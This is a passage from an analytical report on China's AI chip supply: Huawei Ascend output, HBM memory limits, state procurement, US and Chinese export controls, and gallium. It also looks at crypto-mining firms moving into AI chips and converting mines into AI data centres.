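If SMIC gives Ascend a third of its 60,000 wafers a month, and each wafer holds 80 dies of which 30% work, Ascend gets 480,000 good dies a month, or 5.8 million a year. That is enough for 2.9 million 910Cs, which use two dies each. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could yield "millions" of dies a month. This looks like a slip, because they also forecast that SMIC could make just over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with its full advanced capacity, which is only about 830,000 dies a month.

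Other estimates are much lower. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a number that Patel and colleagues reject. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That would be enough for at most 800,000 two-die accelerators, if Huawei could get the memory.

### Why memory may run out before processor dies

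Each 910C needs two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so extra dies don't help Huawei if it runs out of memory.

China stockpiled memory as well as dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung shipped about 7 million of those in December 2024, after the United States announced its controls but before companies had to comply.

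They expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025. But by their own shipment figures, Huawei needed only 8 to 9 million stacks for the accelerators it shipped in 2024 and 2025, assuming single-die chips use four stacks each. The stock may therefore have lasted into 2026, unless the rest went to other designers, was damaged or was tied up in unfinished chips.

Without it, China depends on smuggled memory and on CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary memory chips. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had unlimited memory. They also noticed that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

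CXMT has plenty of wafers. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned 10% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. But it has difficulty turning ordinary DRAM into HBM, which requires tools to drill connections through the silicon and bond the dies into a stack. One bad layer can ruin a stack, so a small failure rate per layer leads to a much larger one per stack. If each layer has a 97% chance of working, a twelve-die stack has a yield of 0.97¹², or 69%. At 90% per layer, the yield is 28%.

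Reported yields are close to these illustrative ones. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E (the generation before HBM4) is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to pay to make about 2.8 times as many parts as SK Hynix for each usable one. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

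Reports differ on when production began. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, while Reuters' sources said in late October that limited production would start within two months. The earlier output may have been samples, which CXMT has sent to several chip designers. Either way, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) finds that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in November.

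Huawei now ships accelerators with HBM of its own design but doesn't say who makes it. The forecast of 250,000 accelerators didn't allow for this source. Nobody outside the company seems to know how much of this memory it has, but prices suggest it isn't enough. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) puts the increase for one Huawei chip, the Ascend 950DT, at 60%.

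### Ascend against Rubin

The 950DT has the fastest memory in Huawei's current chip family. The table compares it with its predecessor and with two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newest, Rubin. The 950DT figures are those Huawei announced in September 2025, and all the speeds are theoretical peaks.

| Chip | 8-bit, trillion operations per second | 4-bit, trillion operations per second | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, GB per second |
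|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | Not supported | 128 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2,000 | Not supported | 80 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 50,000 | 288 | 22,000 |

Rubin is about 17 times as fast as the Ascend 950DT at 8-bit arithmetic and 25 times at 4-bit, but its memory is only 5.5 times as fast. The gap is therefore smaller when the chips generate answers, because memory bandwidth often limits that work. Hart reports that even the 910C reached 60% to 70% of the H100's performance when running language models.

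Hart also puts the 910C at one-seventh of the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's B300, the chip before Rubin. The 910C has no 4-bit mode, so that ratio fits the 950DT much better. By Huawei's figures, the 950DT is slower than the 910C at 8 bits, although The Straits Times writes that each new Ascend generation will double the computing power of the last. The 950DT does have faster memory and better support for short number formats.

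Huawei also sells a cheaper version, the 950PR, with memory bandwidth of only 1,600 gigabytes a second. It suits prefill, the stage when the chip reads the prompt and needs less bandwidth. Using it for prefill saves the best memory for the chips that need it most.

The successor, the Ascend 960, should arrive sooner than Huawei first planned. *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that the version for training and decode is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the other version in the third quarter. Huawei says each is about twice as good as its predecessor. Twice the 950DT's 4-bit speed would still be less than a tenth of Rubin's. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that it couldn't keep up with demand.

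The gap in output is even wider. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 805,000 accelerators in 2025, which would equal about 140,000 H100s a quarter by 16-bit speed. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in the last quarter of 2025, which was less than a twentieth of its figure for Nvidia.

### Many weaker chips in one system

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, connects 384 of the 910C, mostly by optical fibre. SemiAnalysis compared it that year with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs:

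| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth, TB per second | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's and uses 3.9 times as much power, so each calculation takes about 2.3 times as much energy. A data centre with the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s would need about 186 megawatts with Huawei's system and 81 with Nvidia's. At an illustrative 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost $46 million a year. The chips would cost well over a billion dollars, so this added expense is bearable if the power is available.

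China has added generating capacity quickly. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces had also cut electricity prices by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips.

The Straits Times reports that Huawei will soon be able to link up to 100,000 Ascend chips in one cluster. But large clusters need many processor dies and memory stacks, both of which China is short of. One CloudMatrix system contains 768 dies and 3,072 stacks. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Their combined 8-bit speed would equal that of about 80,000 H100s, less than 5% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

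DeepSeek wants those chips to run its models. Like other leading Chinese developers, it still relies largely on Nvidia for training, where software problems and failed links are more disruptive.

### How Beijing steers buyers

The Chinese government supports the industry with money and orders. The third round of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and has put $2 billion into CXMT.

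In May 2026 the Chinese government added AI chips to its list of "secure and reliable" technology, according to ABS News Service's *China Localises AI Chips* (2026). Two official bodies test products for the list and certify them for three years. Government agencies and central state-owned companies treat the list as a purchasing catalogue, so they are unlikely to buy a chip without a certificate. Private companies such as ByteDance don't have to follow it.

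In September 2025, Chinese regulators told large internet companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia chip designed for China, according to the Financial Times. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres less than 30% complete had to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them.

In January 2026 the US government made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, but Chinese authorities responded inconsistently. Reuters reported in the middle of the month that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip wasn't permitted. Two weeks later it reported that China had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies.

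The government seems to want Nvidia's chips where domestic ones aren't good enough, without letting buyers grow dependent on them again. That would explain why it approves companies individually instead of setting a clear rule. This approach is also a sensible response to a supplier that American officials can cut off at any time.

The policy has helped domestic designers win orders. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that both companies should gain a much larger share of the AI server market. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, claims that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). His claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of quality because the US and Chinese governments have kept most of Nvidia's chips out of China.

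### An American warning to Huawei's customers

The United States has also tried to discourage the use of chips made in China. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), dated 13 May, warned that anyone who uses Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D may break American export rules. General Prohibition 10 bars people from buying, storing, using or servicing a controlled item if they know that someone violated the rules in connection with it.

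BIS reasons that almost any advanced Chinese AI chip has such a violation in its past. Because of the foreign direct product rule, the designer probably needed a licence to send the design file to the foundry, and the foundry probably needed one to deliver the finished chips. BIS tells buyers to check with their suppliers that the designer and foundry had these licences. It makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

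The same presumption covers every Chinese-designed chip above the control limits, including the three Ascend chips given as examples. By Huawei's figures, the 950DT has a total processing performance of 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, well over the limit of 4,800 for the strictest controls.

BIS can do little about Ascend chips in Chinese data centres. The warning matters more for a bank or cloud company outside China that needs American technology and could face fines or lose access to it. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, where buyers have to weigh that risk. China's commerce ministry replied in May 2025 that anyone who helped enforce the American measure might violate Chinese law, so a multinational company could breach American rules by using the chips and Chinese law by refusing to.

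### Gallium

China's best-known countermeasure concerns gallium, a metal of which it produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. An accelerator needs hardly any gallium because processor dies are mainly silicon. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in radar, lasers, power electronics and the optical links between servers.

China controls gallium because its alumina refineries extract it on a scale and at a price that drove most others out. Akimitsu explains that gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ores and has no deposits of its own, so any country with a large alumina refinery could extract it. Akimitsu concludes that governments can change this concentration by paying for new capacity, because it doesn't depend on geology.

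China has tightened and relaxed its controls several times:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Exporters need a licence to send gallium abroad |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports to the United States, in principle |
| July 2025 | Restrictions on exporting gallium extraction technology |
| November 2025 | Ban suspended until 27 November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Suspension extended until 27 January 2027 |

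The December 2024 ban came one day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. The ban also covered germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) suspended it in *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports the latest extension of the suspension.

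Under the suspension, exporters still need licences, and sales to American military users remain banned, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) connect the two-month extension with the current trade truce. The US suspension of its rule on companies owned by listed organisations ends on 10 January, so both governments can soon threaten to bring back a restriction.

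The extraction technology may matter more in the long run. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that the ministry restricted its export after a public consultation. A foreign refinery that wants to recover gallium therefore can't simply buy the Chinese method. It has to develop its own or find another supplier.

Gallium shows why China can gain more by threatening to withhold a material than by withholding it. The United States consumes about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, worth $20 million at an illustrative $1,000 a kilogram. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, which is far more than the metals cost but a very small share of the American economy. Buyers can also get some metal through third countries, and a long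 ban would make refineries elsewhere profitable. Alcoa, an American aluminium company, already plans to recover gallium in Western Australia with support from the American, Australian and Japanese governments.

Rare-earth magnets have given China more leverage, since carmakers and many other manufacturers need them. Patel and colleagues report that after China cut off shipments in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to get magnet shipments restarted. If he was right, China used its control of magnets to regain access to Nvidia's chips.

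### Draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of export-controlled technologies. The change would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) provides the list in English. CSET interprets the earlier addition of battery manufacturing as a sign that China believes it leads the world in that field.

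Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the official annex. These AI technologies would need a licence:

- models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models that rank among the world's ten best in public tests
- agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 60 of them working at once and at least 200 tools
- the design of AI chips at 14 nm or below, and advanced packaging
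- the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators

An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 69 million hours to do 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 25 times the chip time DeepSeek reported for V3, China's best-known model of 2024, so V3 would have fallen below the threshold. The ranking test is likely to cover more models.

Chinese companies could still serve foreign customers through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would need permission to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad. Technology that is already public would stay unrestricted, and new open-source releases would get simplified licensing. China would thus control the know-how behind its models while leaving remote access to them open, whereas the United States has just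 restricted remote access to its chips.

The part on chip design gives Beijing little leverage today, because few foreign companies want to copy a 14 nm or 7 nm Chinese accelerator. But it could affect Chinese designers. If officials count a design file as restricted technology, a Chinese company would need a Chinese licence, as well as any American one, to use a foreign foundry. That would push still more orders towards SMIC.

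The public comment period closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. A week after that, the AI company MiniMax said it had registered transfers of some of its models.

### Near self-sufficiency or a lasting gap?

Forecasts for China's chip industry look contradictory. Morgan Stanley predicted in 2025 that China would make 82% of the AI processors it uses by 2027, up from 34% in 2024. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicted in December 2025 that Huawei's output of computing power would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% that year to 2% in 2027.

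Both could come true, because they measure different things. If D is the computing power that a country buys from domestic suppliers and M the amount it imports, its self-sufficiency is

D / (D + M)

If China buys 1 million domestic accelerators and 2 million foreign ones of equal speed, its self-sufficiency is 33%. If imports then fall to 200,000 and domestic output doesn't change, self-sufficiency rises to 83%, although the country gets 1.2 million accelerators instead of 3 million. High self-sufficiency may therefore reflect a shortage as much as a strong industry.

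Total computing power is the better measure of how much AI China can train and run, and by that measure the forecasts of a lasting gap have more support. Worldwide sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even if Huawei doubled the speed of its chips every year, it would need to sell about 26% more of them each year to keep its share of those sales.

Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argues that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap. CloudMatrix supports this view for single systems, but it doesn't help with total supply, which depends on dies and memory.

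Supply could improve quickly if CXMT solved its yield problem. If the higher estimates of SMIC's wafer capacity are right, Huawei could increase its output several times over once it had the memory. Patel and colleagues think CXMT could make tens of millions of memory stacks a year with less than half of its wafers if it had the right tools, so they urge Washington to block those tools.

China will probably take longer to match Nvidia's speed per chip, because TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes depend on EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

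## What does the entry of crypto-hardware makers change?

Cryptocurrency companies have entered AI in two ways. A few makers of mining chips, including Bitmain, have designed AI chips, though most have had very low sales. A larger group of bitcoin miners has turned mines into AI data centres, usually to house Nvidia's chips, and some of these companies now earn most of their revenue from AI.

Neither the chip designers nor the data centre operators have visibly hurt Nvidia, and the operators have probably helped it. The operators add computing power, but much of it goes to customers who already have plenty. The chip designers matter more for export controls, because a mining-chip company can have an account at an advanced foundry without attracting much attention.

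### Canaan's AI chips

Nangeng Zhang founded Canaan, a rival of Bitmain in mining machines, in China in 2013. It now has its headquarters in Singapore. Canaan began work on AI chips in 2016, soon after Bitmain, but it aimed at small devices from the start. In its annual report for 2024, Canaan lists three chips:

| Chip | Process | Released | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| K210 | 28 nm | September 2018 | Late 2018 |
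| K510 | 28 nm | July 2021 | Late 2021 |
| K230 | 12 nm | November 2022 | Early 2024 |

Each chip combines RISC-V processor cores with a small neural-network accelerator, and customers put them in products such as smart door locks and meters. Jon Peddie Research's *K210 puts RISC-V AI on the edge in 2018* credits the first chip with helping create the market for cheap edge AI. Developers could buy a K210 board with a camera for less than $30.

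Canaan's AI chip business brought in little money. RTTNews' *Canaan To Discontinue AI Semiconductor Business* reports that the unit had sales of about $0.9 million in 2024 and accounted for nearly 15% of Canaan's operating expenses. Those expenses were $142.8 million, so the unit cost about $21 million, or roughly $24 for every dollar of sales. It also employed 112 of Canaan's 263 research and development staff.

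Canaan announced in June 2025 that it would close its AI chip unit (Chen, 2025). It had first looked for a buyer, according to a CoinDesk article carried by Cryptonewz (2025).

Canaan's *Form 20-F* for 2025 is consistent with the exit. It describes only mining products and no longer lists the edge-chip group among the research staff. But Canaan has a new group of 78 people working on "advanced computing architecture", so it hasn't given up all research beyond its current mining chips.

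### Do two failures prove much?

Two failed attempts, by Bitmain and Canaan, are too few to show that mining companies can't design AI chips. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, two attempts would both fail 64% of the time (0.8²). It would take 14 attempts for the probability that all of them failed to drop below 5%.

Both companies also had other troubles. Bitmain's founders fell out while the cryptocurrency market was collapsing, and Canaan lost $414 million in 2023 and $250 million in 2024. A richer or more united company might have kept going until its chips sold.

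These troubles don't explain everything. Bitmain's AI chips earned very little even in early 2018, when the company was very profitable and its founders hadn't yet split. Canaan sold AI chips for almost seven years under the same chief executive. It gave up on them when bitcoin was worth around $100,000, in a year when its total revenue almost doubled. A cryptocurrency slump can't explain that timing, although earlier losses may have limited what Canaan could invest.

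Other mining-chip companies have had different results. Bitfury, an early maker of mining chips, helped start Axelera AI, a Dutch company that sells inference chips for edge devices and has raised more than $200 million. Innosilicon, a Chinese chip designer that also sold mining machines, moved into GPUs. In 2025 it announced a GPU with high-bandwidth memory and said the chip could run CUDA programs. Neither company's results can be attributed to mining experience alone, because Axelera also drew on imec, a Belgian research institute, and Innosilicon had designed circuits for other companies long before it made mining chips.

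There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that experience with mining chips wasn't enough to create demand for AI chips, even when the company could design and manufacture them. Neither Bitmain nor Canaan spent several billion dollars and ten years trying to build a competitive data centre accelerator, so it is still unknown whether a mining company could succeed that way.

### Turning a mine into an AI data centre

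A large bitcoin mine already has a grid connection, which can take years to get for a new site. To host AI servers, the owner usually has to rebuild most of the rest. Mining machines can run in sheds with simple fans and switch off when electricity is expensive, but AI servers need fast fibre connections, backup power and, increasingly, liquid cooling.

The owner can then rent out the building, power and cooling to a tenant that brings its own chips, which is called colocation. Or it can buy accelerators and rent out their computing power, which brings in more revenue per megawatt but requires far more capital.

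Core Scientific, an American company, chose colocation. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) reports colocation revenue of $215.4 million for the third quarter of 2026, with customers paying for 485 megawatts. A year earlier, mining for itself and for others brought in $66.1 million of the company's $81.1 million revenue (Core Scientific, 2025). The remaining $15 million came from colocation, so colocation revenue grew about 14-fold in a year.

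Core Scientific plans to leave mining altogether by the end of 2026 because colocation is more profitable. Colocation had a margin of 60%, while mining made a gross loss of $7.5 million (채, 2026, *채굴은 750만 달러 매출총손실, 임대는 마진 60%…코어사이언티픽이 채굴을 버리는 이유*).

IREN, an Australian company with large sites in North America, buys chips and runs its own AI cloud. Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* (2026) reports AI revenue of $200 million in the same quarter and mining revenue of $28 million, down from $67 million three months earlier. The increase in AI revenue followed the delivery of a new data centre, Horizon 1, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026).

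The table shows analysts' average forecasts for six miners, which Ansari (2026) published in February, and the two available results. The forecasts cover a whole year and the results one quarter, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Company | AI and related computing, share of 2024 revenue | Forecast share for 2026 | Actual share, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREN | 3% | 71% | 88% |
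| Core Scientific | 5% | 71% | About 92% |
| TeraWulf | Negligible | 70% | |
| Cipher | Negligible | 34% | |
| HIVE | 7% | 15% | |
| Riot | Not given | 13% | |

Bloomberg Law's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) also forecast in April that the large miners would get most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year. It cited falling token prices and rising energy costs as reasons. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) reported that the average price of the bitcoin mined by MARA, another large miner, was 37% lower in the third quarter than a year before. MARA also wants to lease out data centres, but two of its planned leases may be delayed until 2027.

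Bitdeer, the company that Jihan Wu split off from Bitmain, designs mining chips and also runs an AI cloud. Fortune's *Bitdeer* puts the company's share of the world's bitcoin-mining power at about 7% in March 2026. In 2025 Bitdeer reported nearly 3 gigawatts of power capacity, including sites it had yet to build, but its AI cloud still contributed very little revenue. Wu once hoped that Bitmain would sell its own AI chips in large numbers, but at Bitdeer he buys Nvidia's chips.

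These businesses carry considerable risk. *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026) points to Core Scientific's heavy debt and its dependence on one dominant tenant. IREN lost $263 million in the September quarter. It has also pushed its target of $4 billion in annualised AI revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026).

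### Do they weaken Nvidia?

A mining-chip company could weaken Nvidia by selling accelerators to customers who would otherwise buy Nvidia's. Bitmain briefly tried this, while Canaan instead sold chips for door locks and cameras. Nvidia's AI computing revenue in its fiscal year to January 2025 was about 114,000 times Canaan's AI sales in 2024. Innosilicon's GPU could affect Nvidia more if it sells well, but mostly in China, where the American and Chinese governments already keep out most of Nvidia's chips.

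Most of the available evidence suggests that data centre operators are strengthening Nvidia's position. IREN's largest early contract, signed with Microsoft in November 2025, was worth $9.7 billion and called for Nvidia GPUs. Core Scientific's main tenant is CoreWeave, which mostly uses Nvidia chips. An operator could still weaken Nvidia by giving competing chips the power and space they need.

Nvidia also makes much more money from a converted mine than the landlord does. Core Scientific's revenue works out at

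$215.4 million × 4 / 485 MW ≈ $1.8 million per megawatt per year

though the real figure may be somewhat higher if some of the capacity came into use during the quarter. By SiliconANGLE's estimate, Nvidia can earn about $40 million per megawatt from its Vera Rubin systems. Core Scientific would need more than 20 years to collect that much rent, and Nvidia can sell another set of chips when the first is out of date.

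But some mines now help Nvidia's competitors. Core Scientific has contracts for about 1.1 gigawatts with CoreWeave and AMD, according to 채. CoreWeave had reserved about 590 megawatts by 2025. If that hasn't changed, AMD has roughly half a gigawatt, presumably for its own GPUs. In 2025, TeraWulf leased part of a New York State site to the cloud company Fluidstack, and Google guaranteed some of Fluidstack's payments. The Information reported that Google also planned to put TPUs in a Fluidstack data centre in New York.

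Miners who lease out their sites don't usually choose the chips installed there. AMD and Google already had competitive chips and could afford large commitments before they approached the miners. Converted mines may let them grow faster, but the challenge to Nvidia comes from the chip designers.

### Do mining chips take wafers from AI?

Mining chips could also affect Nvidia by using wafers that TSMC would otherwise turn into accelerators. Bitmain moved its mining chips to 7 nm in 2018, so at least some of them need the same kind of production line as AI chips. But mining chips don't need the high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, such as CoWoS, that AI accelerators use. When either of those limits accelerator production, making fewer mining chips wouldn't increase it.

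Canaan's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many wafers are involved. The company bought wafers from two main foundries in 2025, which it doesn't name, and they made up 57.8% of its procurement. Its product costs before write-downs were about $366 million. If procurement was about the same size and a wafer cost an illustrative $15,000, Canaan bought

0.578 × $366,000,000 / $15,000 ≈ 14,000 wafers

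A fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month would make these in about 11 days. Bitmain is much larger than Canaan. If the whole mining industry used ten times as many wafers as Canaan, it would spend around $2.1 billion a year on them, or about 1% of TSMC's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

Even 14,000 wafers could matter if processor dies were the bottleneck and both kinds of chip used the same process. At 40 good dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, those wafers would be enough for 280,000 accelerators. The share of TSMC's revenue may therefore understate the possible effect.

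Mining companies are still in a weak position to compete for wafers. Canaan's gross profit on products was $53.6 million in 2025, or about $3,800 per wafer by this estimate. If Nvidia earns a gross profit of $75,000 on each GPU and that GPU's share of the system, as in the earlier example of a custom chip, it earns $1.5 million on a wafer with enough dies for 20 GPUs. Nvidia could pay far more for the wafer than Canaan could and still make a profit.

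Canaan usually has to pay at least half the price of its wafers in advance and then waits four to six months for them. It warns investors that foundries may favour larger customers or those with long-term contracts. The AI boom therefore seems more likely to leave mining companies short of wafers than mining demand is to leave AI chip companies short.

### Do they widen access to computing power?

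Converted mines would widen access if they added capacity that nobody else could have supplied as soon, and if people outside the largest AI companies could afford to use it. The first condition probably holds where a grid connection is the main obstacle. Where chips are the main obstacle, a new site mostly changes where the chips run.

Core Scientific's 485 megawatts could power about 330,000 H100s at Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts each. With the newer GB200 chips, the same power would supply the equivalent of about 590,000 H100s. Either figure is only around 1% of the world's capacity in mid-2026, although a single former mining company provides it.

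The second condition is harder to meet. IREN's best-known customer is Microsoft, and CoreWeave rents much of its capacity to OpenAI and other large AI companies. These buyers prefer long contracts, and so do the lenders that finance companies like IREN and CoreWeave.

IREN's customers reserve capacity in advance. EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026) puts the company's contracted backlog at $20.3 billion and its annual recurring revenue from operating capacity at $1 billion. The backlog equals about 20 years of revenue at the current rate, or five years at the $4 billion a year IREN hopes to reach.

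Smaller customers get some of the benefit. In 2025 IREN signed contracts with Together AI and Fireworks AI, two companies that give other developers access to AI models and computing. More landlords also means that CoreWeave and similar companies can rent instead of building everything themselves. That could lower prices once chips are less scarce, but there isn't yet good evidence that it has.

The failed chip businesses gave more people access to hardware for small AI models. A student could buy a K210 board and run a small image-recognition model without renting cloud computing. The board was useful for learning and for simple products, but it couldn't train or run a large language model.

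### Do they make state control harder?

Export controls become harder to enforce if a company that isn't usually suspected can obtain a restricted chip without the foundry or officials noticing. A background in crypto mining can help a company do this by giving it experienced engineers, a record of paying for large orders and an ordinary reason to use advanced processes.

Sophgo's orders are the strongest evidence for this concern, because they appear to have supplied Huawei with millions of dies. One such case can matter a great deal, even if most mining-chip companies obey the rules.

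Crypto companies aren't necessarily unusually dangerous. Sophgo was already an AI chip company when it placed the disputed orders, and a Chinese designer of phone or car chips could also have had a plausible reason to use TSMC. Megaspeed, the buyer at the centre of the December 2026 Senate hearing on chip smuggling, grew out of a Chinese gaming company, so officials who watched only former mining companies would have missed it.

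A mining-chip customer would also find it hard to pass off AI accelerators as mining chips. The foundry can see from the masks that an accelerator die is far larger, and the customer would have to explain why it suddenly wanted large dies. TSMC would also have to clear the order under the foundry rule of January 2025.

A company's headquarters can be a poor guide to risk. Canaan has its head office in Singapore, but it also has research subsidiaries in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai and an assembly plant in China. There is no public evidence that it has diverted chips, but BIS would still need more than its address to judge where its designs and orders come from.

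Chinese policy may give mining-chip companies more reason to look for other work. In February 2026 the Chinese authorities barred makers of mining machines from selling them in China. Canaan had earned about 41% of its 2025 revenue from machines and parts from Chinese customers. A designer that loses such a market but keeps its engineers and foundry accounts could turn to legitimate new products, or to customers who want to hide their identity. The latter is speculative, but it would take a foundry little effort to check large changes in what these companies order.

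Data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. Officials can find them more easily than they can find out who is using the chips, especially if one cloud company rents the chips to another. Each additional company that rents out chips has to check its customers, and former crypto miners may have little experience of export law.

The site's location also matters because the remote-access rule works through exports. BIS may have less control over a mine in Texas that buys its chips within the United States and rents them to a foreign customer. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap if Congress passed it.
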